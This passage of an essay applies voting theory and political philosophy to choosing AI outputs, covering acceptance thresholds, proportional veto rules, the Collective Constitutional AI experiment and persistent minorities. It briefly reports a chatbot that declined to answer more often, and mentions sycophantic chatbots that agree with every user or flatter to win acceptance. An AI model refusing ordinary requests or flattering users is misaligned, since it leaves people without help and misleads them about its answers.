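Lackner and Maly recommend perpetual voting particularly for groups without extreme views. If 10 percent of users want a chatbot to insult the other 90 percent, they shouldn't get their way in every tenth conversation. People who believe that the Earth is flat shouldn't decide one geography answer in ten either.

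Taking turns is also wrong for decisions that must treat like cases alike. If an AI system helps decide benefit claims, two people with identical circumstances should get the same result, even if one applies in a majority week and the other in a minority week. A forum that changed its rules on deleting posts every few days would be unfair in the same way, and its users would not know what they were allowed to write.

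A developer can handle most of these cases by removing options that are false, dangerous or discriminatory, then letting groups take turns choosing from the rest. Choices such as which topic leads a weekly newsletter, or which local project an AI-written bulletin features, suit turn-taking because they come up often and a bad one does little lasting harm. The developer still has to decide who writes the list of forbidden options, since a majority could use it to exclude everything the minority wants.

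## Should a minority be able to block an output?

A minority should be able to block the few outputs it finds worst, and voting theorists have designed rules that let every group veto a share of the outputs in proportion to its size. Such a veto does little for people who reject nearly everything, because a tenth of the population can block at most about a tenth of the outputs.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* studies which options a group should consent to. Each person ranks a list of options and marks the ones they accept. A rule then returns the options that have collective consent, which may be all, some or none of the list. Whoever runs the system chooses from the returned options. For a developer, the list could hold 20 possible replies to a sensitive question, or 20 settings for how readily a chatbot refuses requests.

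### What a head count leaves out

A 90 percent threshold is one such rule. As mentioned earlier, threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option on its own and also meet three milder conditions. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A rule that judges an output independently of the others can use only one fact about each person, namely whether they accept that output. How they rank it against the rest can't matter.
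2. If the rule also ignores who people are, only the number of acceptances matters.
3. If an extra acceptance never hurts an output, any number above a passing number also passes, so the rule amounts to a minimum.
4. If the rule treats two outputs alike whenever everyone rates them equally, the minimum is the same for all outputs.

Step 1 discards information about how strongly a minority objects and whether its members agree on an alternative. Suppose ten of 100 people reject output X, all rank it last of 20 outputs, and agree on what they would prefer. Ten others reject output Y, but only mildly dislike it, and each would replace it with something different. Both outputs have 90 acceptances, so every threshold rule passes both or fails both. A rule that protects the ten who reject X has to compare X with the other outputs, so it gives up independence.

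### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule of this kind, the proportional veto core. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* adapts it to people who also say what they accept, and calls the result the disapproval veto core. A group that makes up a share s of the population blocks an output if

- every member rejects the output, and
- more than a share 1 − s of all the outputs are ones that every member prefers to it.

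The core consists of the outputs that no group blocks. Moulin's original version has only the second condition.

Suppose ten people in 100 agree completely and the list has 20 outputs. To block an output, they must all prefer more than 90 percent of the list to it. Since 90 percent of 20 is 18, they must prefer at least 19 outputs to it, so they can block only the one they rank last. Equivalently, each person holds slightly less than a fifth of a veto, and a full veto blocks one output. Ten people together hold slightly less than two vetoes, so they can block one output.

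If the ten reject all 20 outputs, blocking one leaves 19 that they also reject, so their personal rejection rates are still 100 percent. The developer may every time choose the output that the ten rank second to last, because the rule, unlike turn-taking, does not account for past losses.

The veto helps people more when they strongly reject a few outputs. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) restates two of Moulin's results about the original veto core. It always contains at least one option, and it never contains an option that more than n/m people rank last, where n is the number of people and m is the number of options. With 100 people and 20 outputs, six people who rank the same output last can remove it.

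Members of a blocking group have to agree on which outputs are better, and this requirement is hard to relax. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger veto, in which each member only has to prefer enough outputs to the blocked one, and members don't have to prefer the same ones. This veto can block every output. Suppose two people rank three outputs in opposite orders. Each can block their own last choice, and together they can block the middle one because each prefers a different output to it.

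Proportional vetoes can also leave the majority with a worse output. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) models people and options as points in a space, where everyone prefers closer options. With m options, an option in the proportional veto core can have a total distance from the voters up to 2m − 1 times that of the best option. With 20 options that is 39 times, while the best guarantee any non-random rule can give is 3 times. A version of the core that weights options by their first-place votes achieves 3, but it protects minorities less. These are worst-case figures, so they don't predict the result on a typical list.

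### When everyone can block something

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* gives an example with more outputs than people. There are ten people and 11 outputs. Each person rejects a different one of the first ten outputs and ranks it last. Everyone also rejects the eleventh output and ranks it second to last.

Each of the first ten outputs has 90 percent acceptance, so all ten meet the acceptance bound. But each person is a tenth of the population and prefers ten of the 11 outputs, or 91 percent, to the one they rank last, which is enough for that person to block it alone. Each person blocks a different one of the ten, so only the output that nobody accepts remains in the core.

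A 90 percent threshold is a much more sensible rule than the veto core, which sets no minimum level of acceptance. Under the veto core, an output can pass simply because no group agrees on enough alternatives to block it.

The approval-weighted veto core fixes this by measuring a group against the people who accept the output instead of against the whole population. A group blocks an output that all its members reject if

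(people in the group)/(people who accept the output) > 1 − (share of outputs that all members prefer to it).

Under this rule, an output passes only if at least half of the people accept it. In the example with 11 outputs, the rule returns none of them.

A developer can also raise the minimum by multiplying everyone's veto by a constant, ω. The minimum acceptance rate is then 1 − 1/ω, so a 90 percent minimum requires a tenfold veto. The table shows how many of 20 outputs a united group can block if its members reject all 20 and the rest of the 100 people accept them all:

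| People in the group | 90 percent threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted | Tenfold veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| 11 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 30 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 49 | 20 | 9 | 19 | 20 |

Under the threshold, a minority's power to block an output jumps at 10 percent. The tenfold veto makes that power rise steeply with the group's size instead, but it gives every individual the power to block an output. The approval-weighted rule keeps a small group's power close to proportional to its size and nearly doubles the power of a group just short of half.

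The approval-weighted rule does not guarantee an output to release. Moulin showed that no rule can both give groups more than a proportional veto and always leave at least one option. A developer who uses the approval-weighted rule therefore needs a plan for when every output is blocked, such as writing new outputs or keeping the old system.

Under the plain and scaled versions of the rule, an extra person who rejects an output can make it pass, because they reduce the blocking group's share of the population without necessarily joining the group. When *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* tested a doubled veto on votes about AI responses, 31 of 319 lists contained an output that would have failed if some of the people rejecting it had not taken part. The approval-weighted rule avoids this problem because it counts only the people who accept, although a developer can still weaken a minority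 by adding satisfied users.

Whether an equally natural rule exists with a minimum above one half is still an open question. A developer committed to a 90 percent bound could release only outputs that reach 90 percent acceptance and that no group blocks under the disapproval veto core. In the table's example, the group of ten could then block one output instead of none.

### Five sets of votes

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* also compares the rules on five collections of votes:

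- **AI responses:** 319 lists from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which annotators ranked four responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable.
- **Synthetic voters:** 600 computer-generated elections with 50 voters and five options.
- **Political elections:** nine surveys of real voters.
- **Kidney allocation:** 60 lists of 100 simulated patients, with votes derived from the priorities of 301 survey respondents.
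- **Self-driving cars:** 60 lists of 100 policies, with 137 countries as the voters and votes derived from their residents' answers to moral dilemmas.

The researchers used a majority threshold, under which an option passes if at least half of the voters accept it, and counted how often each rule passed an option that another principle would exclude:

| Votes | Lists | Majority threshold passes an option that the disapproval veto core blocks | Disapproval veto core passes an option that fewer than half accept |
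|---|---|---|---|
| AI responses | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic voters | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted rule has zeros in both columns, as the theory guarantees. The disapproval veto core did very badly on its own. In the kidney lists, the least accepted option it passed typically had support from only 8 percent of voters.

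The results for AI responses have no bearing on a minority of 10 percent, though they may look like evidence that thresholds fail minorities in practice. With four responses, a group can prefer at most three of them, or 75 percent, to the one it wants to block, so it needs more than 25 percent of the voters to block it. At most 10 percent of people reject a response that meets a 90 percent bound, which is too few to form such a group. More generally, the disapproval veto core adds nothing to a 90 percent bound unless the list has at least 11 outputs.

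The researchers counted a response as accepted whenever an annotator hadn't flagged it, which probably overstates acceptance. They also left out prompts where nobody flagged anything. They analysed each prompt separately, so the results don't show whether the same annotators kept flagging responses.

A simpler finding, and perhaps a more useful one for developers, is that neither the majority threshold nor the approval-weighted rule gives priority to an output that everyone accepts. For 175 of the 319 prompts, at least one of the four responses had no flags. Yet the majority threshold also passed a flagged response for 150 of those prompts, and the approval-weighted rule did so for 132. The paper's remedy is to compare the surviving options in pairs, counting an accepted option as better than a rejected one. If there are options that everyone accepts, this step keeps exactly those.

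### Blocking part of a set

Sometimes a developer adopts several outputs together, such as ten rules that a chatbot must follow in every conversation. Even if no group can block any single rule, one group may rank most of the ten near the bottom.

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends the veto core to such sets. It opens with the example of a university department that wants ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Everyone has to follow all ten, so it isn't enough for each group to like some of them. Under the extended core, a group can limit the number of options it dislikes in the set. For example, if there are five options for two places, and more than half of the voters prefer two of the options to two others, those voters can veto at least one of the two they dislike.

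Aziz and colleagues prove that a suitable set always exists. One can build it by choosing an option from the ordinary veto core, removing it from the list, and repeating until the set is full. Checking whether a given set qualifies is computationally hard in general, but checking it for one group is fast. An auditor who has already found a persistent minority could therefore test whether a developer's rules are fair to that minority by this standard.

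A group's veto power still depends on its size. The veto is based on how people rank the options, so it can't produce an acceptable set for people who reject all of them.

### Drawing from an unlimited supply

A chatbot can write a practically unlimited number of statements, and nobody can rank them all. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the veto core to this situation. The paper starts from the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that turns people's opinions into possible group statements and chooses among them with the Schulze voting rule, which can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority.

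Instead of counting statements, Chooi and colleagues measure a set of statements by how likely the AI model is to produce one of them. A group with a share s of the population blocks a statement if there are others that all its members prefer and that have a combined probability of more than 1 − s + ε. The number ε is a margin of error. The procedure for finding a statement that no group can block is short:

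1. Have the model write a large batch of statements.
2. Pick a person at random, ask which remaining statement they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

The batch size that guarantees success grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of people. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no method can work if the number of statements or questions it uses grows more slowly than 1/ε².

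For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, however, the formula for the guarantee requires about 48,000 statements and as many questions. Nobody can pick a least favourite out of 48,000 statements, and splitting the task into comparisons of two at a time would take more than a billion answers. A batch of only 60 statements has at least a 95 percent chance of containing a suitable one, so the hard part is identifying it.

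The margin also reduces or removes a small minority's protection. With a margin of 5 points, a group of 10 percent has only the veto power that a group of 5 percent would have without one, and a group of 5 percent has none.

In practice, much smaller samples worked well. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each on a political topic, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each selection method then saw only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, or less. The researchers scored a statement by the smallest margin at which no group could block it, so lower scores are better. On abortion, the average scores in percentage points were:

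| Method | Varied population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| A veto-based voting rule | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT writes a statement knowing only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| GPT writes a statement after reading the 20 statements | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| GPT writes a statement after reading about the 20 people | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Random choice | 6.1 | 17.5 |

In the varied population, the Schulze rule scored 1.1, and choosing the statement with the most first-place votes scored 8.7, worse than choosing at random.

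The language model's compromises were good for a varied population but poor for one that leaned strongly to one side. A developer who asks a model to write something everyone can accept, without consulting the people concerned, could therefore get a poor compromise for an unusual community. Since a language model also supplied the people's rankings, the experiment can't show how real conservatives would react.

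### Who writes the list?

All these vetoes let a group block a share of a list, so whoever writes the list controls how much protection they give. The ten people in the earlier example can block one output from a list of 20. If the developer adds two outputs that they like even less, the list has 22 and they can block two. They use both blocks on the additions, so the output they originally ranked last gets through.

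Padding can also help the minority. If the developer adds 80 slightly different versions of outputs that the ten people like, the list has 100 outputs and those ten people can block nine. All nine could be from the original 20, even though nobody's opinions have changed.

Chooi and colleagues see some of this dependence as useful. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Ignoring the margin, any group larger than 1 percent can block the insults if its members all prefer the neutral summaries. If the list had just one neutral and one insulting statement, a group would need more than half of the population to block the insult. The Schulze rule is designed to ignore duplicates, so if a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins even against 99 interchangeable neutral statements.

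The solution only works if people accept that the model writing the statements is a fair starting point. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a model without the later training that tends to shift its politics, or one that writes each statement from the viewpoint of a randomly drawn member of the population. Drawing members at random gives a minority of 10 percent about a tenth of the statements. A developer should at least commit to a method for producing the list of statements before learning what people will reject.

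### Rejecting for advantage

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* assumes that people answer truthfully, but a veto gives them a reason not to. Under a 90 percent threshold, 11 people in 100 can hold out for their favourite output by rejecting all the others, even ones they find acceptable.

Proportional vetoes give people less to gain from this kind of bluff. The ten people in the earlier example can reject all 20 outputs, but they still block only one. If they pretend to hate a popular output they merely find dull, they have to rank it last, and then they can't block the one they actually hate.

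The bluff benefits the ten if other people will block the intolerable output for them. If six others also rank it last, for example, the ten can leave the blocking to them and veto the dull output instead. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) describes both tactics, blocking an option insincerely and declining to block one. It also gives a fast algorithm that finds a vote that gains an advantage, if one exists, for a person who judges the result by the worst option left in the core. That person would need to know how everyone else voted, so keeping the rankings secret until voting closes makes manipulation harder.

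False rejections do more damage under the approval-weighted rule. Each one can add a member to the blocking group, and it also strengthens the group by reducing the number of people who accept.

### Multiplying acceptance across groups

Group-aware consensus protects minorities by a different route. Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. It then multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement:

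group-aware consensus = (agreement in group 1) × (agreement in group 2) × …

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives a score of 0.38 for a statement with 95 percent agreement in one group and 40 percent in the other, and 0.64 for a statement with 80 percent agreement in both. If the first group makes up 90 percent of the population, the first statement has more support overall, at 89.5 percent compared with 80 percent.

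The Polis formula ignores group size. If nobody in a group agrees with a statement, the score is zero, whether the group has 500 members or five. A minority that forms its own group can therefore block any statement, which is far more power than a proportional veto would give it. A minority that Polis places inside a larger group has no special protection.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this score to choose principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had written 21 statements to start the discussion. They removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

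Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the principles Anthropic already used. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so the figure came from the length of an existing document rather than from a view about how much agreement is enough.

Since neither group's agreement can exceed 100 percent, a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3 percent agreement in each. A statement could pass with about 82 percent agreement overall, well below a 90 percent bound. More than a quarter of one group could have disagreed with every statement that passed, if everyone in the other group agreed. With only two groups, the method couldn't separately protect a persistent minority of a few percent.

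The researchers merged similar statements into 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists them next to the company's own 58, and the two sets overlap by roughly half. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. One of them favours the response that is "most acceptable", without specifying to whom.

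Huang and colleagues trained one model on each set of principles. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, but its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. They think this is because it declined to answer more often. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

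Requiring agreement across groups also removed the most contested questions. One proposed statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the chatbot got no instruction on the matter. Huang and colleagues also let the model weigh the 75 principles against one another when they conflict. A member of a minority could therefore agree with all 75 and still reject most of the replies.

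## Is it wrong for the same minority to lose almost every time?

It is often wrong, but a high rejection rate isn't enough to make it so. The harm to members of the minority matters more, as does whether the developer could have avoided the losses without burdening others as heavily. People may have a separate complaint if they can't challenge the outputs they reject. Philosophers have mostly studied these questions for votes and laws, but much of their work applies to AI systems that people can't easily avoid.

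### The same risk for everyone

The best defence of a 90 percent acceptance bound is that, before anyone knows who will dissent, everyone faces the same risk of rejecting any given output, at most 10 percent. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi similarly proposed judging a society as if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it.

Su (2019), in *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, describes a similar defence of majority rule. Over all possible combinations of votes, each voter breaks a tie equally often, so those who keep losing are unlucky but still equal. The same holds under an acceptance bound. With ten stakeholders, one person's answer decides the result only if exactly eight of the other nine accept. That happens in 9 of the 512 possible combinations of their answers, or 1.8 percent, for every stakeholder, including one who will in fact reject every output.

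The defence fails once anyone can predict the losers. If the same ten people in 100 reject every output, chance picks them only once, and after that they face a 100 percent risk while everyone else faces none. Many of them knew this before the first output because they knew their religion, health or politics. Su cites the objection that asking such people to accept the procedure is like proposing to settle a disagreement with a biased coin. A developer can't save the argument by choosing not to find out who dissents, because the risk has to describe the stakeholders' situation, not the developer's knowledge.

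Even people who didn't know their own views would have reason to care whether rejections fall mostly on the same people. Suppose the harm to a person grows with the square of the share of outputs they reject, because people can manage with an occasional usable answer but not with none. If everyone rejects 10 percent of outputs, the expected harm is 0.1², or 0.01. If a tenth of people reject every output and the rest reject none, it is 0.1 × 1², or 0.1, which is ten times as much.

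The defence is partly right. People do face similar risks when the intraclass correlation is close to zero, which the two-output test can check. The defence also gives a good reason not to require unanimity, since most people, including most occasional dissenters, would do worse if any one person could stop the system. But it doesn't apply to someone who already knows that they will lose.

### Votes without influence

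The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people who disagree about justice can still treat one another as equals if each has an equal say and everyone can see this. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, calls this public equality and argues that it is violated when there is a persistent minority, a group of significant size that never or almost never gets its way in voting. This usually happens because society has split into groups with few shared preferences, and the larger group never needs to compromise.

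Members of such a minority can vote, but they can't affect the law. Christiano thinks this damages the interests that justify giving people a say. They can't correct for the biases of others, feel at home in their society, or see that it regards them as equals.

He thinks a clear violation of public equality removes a democratic decision's authority rather than merely outweighing it. He imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If democratic decisions always carried some weight, the legislature's decision should outweigh such a small wrong to one person, but he thinks it clearly doesn't.

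Christiano proposes giving the minority partial autonomy or strong rights to consultation, which he notes international law also proposes for indigenous peoples. For an AI system, partial autonomy could mean letting a group run its own version, and consultation could mean requiring the developer to hear the group before changing a shared setting. He doesn't conclude that a minority should rule, or that an unelected body would do better. Anyone who proposes such a body needs evidence that it would violate public equality much less.

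How far this applies to AI depends on the system. Christiano's clearest case for democracy is what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with everyone else's. A town whose council uses one AI system for housing, schools and benefits comes fairly close. Chatbot users don't, because they hardly affect each other and can often switch to another product. A single dissenter also falls outside his definition of a persistent minority, however often that person loses.

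The legal scholar Lani Guinier gives a simpler reason for objecting in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). The book opens with a puzzle from a children's magazine about which game a group will play if four children want tag and two want hide-and-seek. The expected answer was tag, by majority vote, but Guinier's four-year-old son said the children would play both, first tag and then hide-and-seek.

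In *Full Representation is Fair for Everyone*, Guinier argues that losers have reason to accept a vote when majorities shift, because today's winners may lose tomorrow and so have a reason to be considerate. A permanent majority lacks that reason, and even a 49 percent minority can only hope that it will follow the golden rule. Under an acceptance bound, 90 people who never expect to be among the dissenters have just as little reason to care what happens to the other ten.

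Guinier didn't want turn-taking everywhere. The New Republic's *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a review of the book, quotes her as saying that it may be necessary to police legislative voting rules in unusual circumstances, when a majority consistently rigs the process to exclude a minority. A developer can produce a persistent minority without rigging anything, by releasing what most people like. Her argument about incentives still applies to that developer, but the accusation of unfair dealing doesn't.

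### Powerless or unlucky?

Arash Abizadeh argues more boldly in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that equal votes can leave members of a persistent minority with less power than other voters. They lack what he calls the power of numbers. A voter has this power if, on many issues, most others would support whatever that voter supports, even though the voter has no influence over them. Political equality may then require unequal procedures, such as a federal system that gives a regional minority extra weight.

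Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, agree that persistent minorities have a complaint but doubt that it concerns individual power. In their main example, 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters repeatedly vote on white supremacy, always along racial lines. No single vote ever changes the result. Abizadeh gives partial credit for any vote on the winning side, but this makes each white voter hardly more powerful than each black voter. A white voter who votes yes shares the credit with 2,000,000 others, and a black voter who switched to yes would share it with 2,000,001.

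The two voters differ in power only if one assumes that whatever made one white voter change sides would have made the other white voters change too. Ingham and Kolodny show that, by the same reasoning, Jones controls the weather if he prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the forecast predicts it. If he had prayed on a dry day, the forecast would have been different and it would probably have rained.

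They also describe five voters, one of whom usually loses. If two others side with that voter 30 percent of the time, that voter's vote is decisive each time. By Abizadeh's own scoring, the frequent loser then has more power than someone who wins 70 percent of the time. This example is less damaging than the one about Jones because it works only if the frequent loser wins more than about 13 percent of the time, so it doesn't cover people who lose almost every time.

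Abizadeh doesn't want to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for being outnumbered, so he defines persistent minorities by social position, such as language, race or class. Ingham and Kolodny's other objection is that his reasoning would still cover the Bolsheviks. They argue that if the other white voters' hypothetical change of mind counts, so should a hypothetical change of mind by people who always vote against whatever the Bolshevik leaders advocate, and then the Bolsheviks lack the power of numbers too.

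Abizadeh has since defended the underlying idea of power in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), though without discussing their article. He imagines a small business owner whose family ties prevent him from moving. The government keeps taxes low because other owners would leave if it raised them. When owners come to want better schools and the higher taxes to pay for them, the government raises taxes. The immobile owner never does anything, but policy changes with his preferences, and Abizadeh counts this as power. By contrast, someone who enjoys clean tap water has no such power over the pipes, which would still supply water if that person came to want kombucha.

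The example resembles AI systems in one way. If most users' tastes change, a developer that trains on their ratings will adjust its system to match, and each of those users benefits without any effort. But if only one owner changed his mind, taxes would stay the same, so the example relies on the kind of comparison that Ingham and Kolodny reject.

One can object to the acceptance bound without settling this dispute. Ingham and Kolodny list other possible grounds for complaint, including unsatisfied preferences, oppressive policies and unequal power between groups. Unequal power is easy to show here, since ten people in 100 can't block an output on their own, while the other 90 can.

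### What majoritarians can say

The simplest majoritarian reply is that every alternative gives some people's votes more weight than others'. Between two options, majority rule always produces a result, counts each vote equally regardless of who casts it, and favours neither option. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, accepts these merits but argues that majority rule is only a method for achieving collective self-rule, and that when the same marginalised group always loses, the majority rules that group as well as itself.

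This reply does little to support a 90 percent bound, which isn't majority rule because 11 rejections outweigh 89 acceptances. A strict majoritarian should object that the bound protects minorities too much. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) is more moderate. It accepts institutions that protect rights and the democratic process but opposes those that systematically let partisan minorities block electoral majorities. *When Should the Majority Rule?* also argues for "robust but minimalist" limits on majorities. By that standard, a minority's veto over a discriminatory benefits rule is easier to defend than a veto over a chatbot's tone.

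Stojanović (2026) replies to Abizadeh in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution* that frequent referendums can solve the problem without limiting the majority, because everyone has many identities. People who lose a vote about language may win one about taxes, so nobody loses every time. The same could happen with a chatbot that answers questions about everything. But safety ratings give an estimate that roughly one person in 200 would reject most of the outputs that pass a 90 percent bound, which suggests that people who usually lose are rare but do exist. A person can also win many votes about parking but lose every vote that affects their religion.

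### Comparing complaints instead of adding them up

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), leads to a different objection. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Each objection must be made on behalf of an individual, and adding together the smaller complaints of many others can't strengthen it.

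Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, a worker trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. He is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon says the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

Suppose a council's AI system must book all appointments the same way, either by phone or with a written form that takes everyone four minutes longer. Five of the 100 residents are deaf, and each has to spend an hour travelling to the office if the system uses the phone. If the other 95 accept phone booking, it meets the 90 percent bound. It also saves 80 minutes in total each time, because the 95 save 380 minutes and the five deaf residents lose 300.

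The next table gives the results after 100 appointments per person. For comparison, its first row assumes that nobody is deaf but that faulty phone lines force a different five people to travel each time, with everyone affected equally often:

| Who has to travel | Result for those five | Result for each of the others | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different five each time | Each saves 1 hour 20 minutes | Saves 1 hour 20 minutes | 133 hours |
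| The same five every time | Each loses 100 hours | Saves 6 hours 40 minutes | 133 hours |

The acceptance rate and the total are the same in both rows. When the faults rotate, everyone comes out ahead and nobody has much to complain about. When they always fall on the same five deaf residents, each of the five loses 100 hours so that others can save less than seven. Scanlon restricts adding up burdens across people, but one person's burdens over time still count together. Contractualism therefore explains why it matters whether rejections fall on the same people.

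A strong reply from people who favour adding up benefits and burdens is that it seems absurd for a developer to spare one person a serious injury instead of sparing a million people slightly less serious ones. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally serious harms, but many critics think numbers should matter more often. Like the worst-group objective, a rule that always favours the strongest single complaint can also demand huge sacrifices for a tiny gain.

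People who add up harms can also reject the acceptance bound, because it ignores how bad each harm is. If each minute of an hour's journey is twice as bad as a minute spent on a longer form, the form also does less total harm, 380 against 600. The objection to only counting how many people accept an output therefore doesn't depend on accepting contractualism.

Contractualism doesn't help every dissenter either. A complaint is decisive only if the alternatives would give nobody else an equally strong one. Someone who finds 100 replies slightly too cheerful has 100 small complaints, which may still add up to only a very weak one.

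In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer needn't wrong an applicant who can try elsewhere. They see a problem when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same people may then lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. They suggest adding some randomness to such decisions so that different employers accept different people.

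By this test, a person who rejects everything from one chatbot has a weak complaint if another suits them. The complaint is much stronger if every available chatbot was trained on similar ratings, or if the system belongs to the town's only council. An auditor who looks at only one system can't tell these situations apart.

### Does wide acceptance make a system legitimate?

Some theorists think that legitimacy requires only acceptance. King (2012), in *Economic theories of democratic legitimacy*, finds this view in the work of the judge Richard Posner and calls it minimalist. On this view, institutions and decisions are legitimate if people widely and voluntarily accept them. A developer could hope to justify a 90 percent bound this way.

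King argues that the principle defeats itself. A legitimate authority has a moral right to enforce its decisions even against people who think them wrong and resist. But the principle mainly justifies coercing people who accept a decision voluntarily and so don't need to be coerced, and it gives the people who do face coercion no reason to comply.

This is a little hasty, because "widely" leaves room for a minority, and a minimalist could say that acceptance by most people justifies coercing the rest. King's stronger point is that acceptance by most people doesn't give the rest a reason to accept the coercion. If a council refuses someone's benefit claim, telling them that 90 percent of residents accept the refusal doesn't answer their objection.

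King also points out that minimalists care only that acceptance is voluntary, not whether anyone has justified the decision. A developer could raise acceptance by making the system more persuasive or flattering while its decisions stayed just as bad.

A defender of the bound can claim more modestly that wide acceptance may be evidence that an output is justifiable, especially if the people judging it are well informed and have varied interests. That evidence is weaker when the 90 who accept the output all benefit at the expense of the ten who don't. King's argument also concerns coercion, whereas a chatbot user can usually ignore a reply they dislike.

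### Whose rejection counts?

King concludes that the state owes all suitably qualified citizens reasons they can accept. The word "qualified" limits who is owed these reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls limits the test of acceptability to reasonable citizens, who are willing to cooperate on fair terms and recognise that sincere, thoughtful people can disagree. David Estlund similarly argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that no one may justify political power by a doctrine that some qualified person would reject.

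Unlike under a 90 percent bound, rejections by unqualified people don't count under these tests, however many there are, and one qualified person's rejection is decisive even if 99 percent of people accept. Rawls and Estlund are also concerned with how the state justifies its power, not with every decision. Someone could reasonably reject many of an AI system's outputs but still have good reason to accept the way the developer chooses them.

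Whoever decides who is qualified can exclude dissenters from the count. Suppose 12 people in 100 reject an output, so acceptance is 88 percent and the output fails the 90 percent bound. If the developer declares three of the 12 unreasonable, acceptance rises to 88 out of 97, or 90.7 percent, and the output passes. Filtering out raters who often disagree can have the same effect.

Estlund tries to prevent arbitrary definitions of who is qualified by requiring that the qualified people accept the standard that picks them out. He recognises that this isn't enough, because many closed groups could meet the requirement. A developer could define qualified stakeholders as those who endorse its guidelines and its right to decide who counts, and all of them would accept that definition. Estlund therefore holds that the standard also has to be correct. That seems right, but it means a developer must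 defend its standard with reasons rather than another vote.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, suggests safeguards for drawing these limits. Whoever excludes a claim should name it, state the rights or safety reason, record who decided, preserve the dissent where that is safe, and provide a way to appeal. These steps make the developer exclude particular claims instead of whole people. A user who wants the system to harass a neighbour loses that claim, but the same user's objection to an inaccurate benefits decision still counts.

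### Three people who reject most outputs

Imagine three people who each reject 90 percent of a system's outputs. Their rows in the acceptance table look alike, but their complaints differ.

The first rejects accurate facts. He believes that the Earth is flat and uses a chatbot mostly for geography. He has no claim to false answers, and other users have a strong interest in getting true ones. Frequent losses don't strengthen his case, because each one deprives him of little that he was entitled to. He should still be able to see the evidence and report mistakes, since a person who is wrong about the shape of the Earth may be right about a misplaced border. If a public body acted on a disputed fact to cut his benefits, he would also need a real chance to challenge it.

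The second has a minority religious practice. She doesn't travel or use a phone on Saturdays, and a hospital's AI system keeps offering her Saturday appointments because most patients like them. Nearly all the objections apply to her case. The hospital can predict her losses, missing treatment is a heavy burden, and offering another day may inconvenience other patients very little. If the hospital ignores her, she also has grounds to doubt that it regards her as an equal. Still, she couldn't reasonably demand that nobody be treated on Saturdays, or that the system never mention other religions.

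The third is merely strict. He ranks replies in the same order as most people but accepts only the very best. He has little reason to feel excluded, because when the developer improves the replies by most people's standards, they also improve by his. He therefore benefits from the majority's influence even though he rejects nearly every reply. He can fairly ask for better replies, but not for a different kind. An expert who is strict because he spots dangerous errors has a stronger claim, since those errors could harm everyone.

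### The right to object

Two papers from 2026 argue that people in a pluralistic society need more than acceptable outputs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that disagreement has to stay visible within a conversation. A chatbot that agrees with every user may seem diverse across the population even though each user hears only their own opinion.

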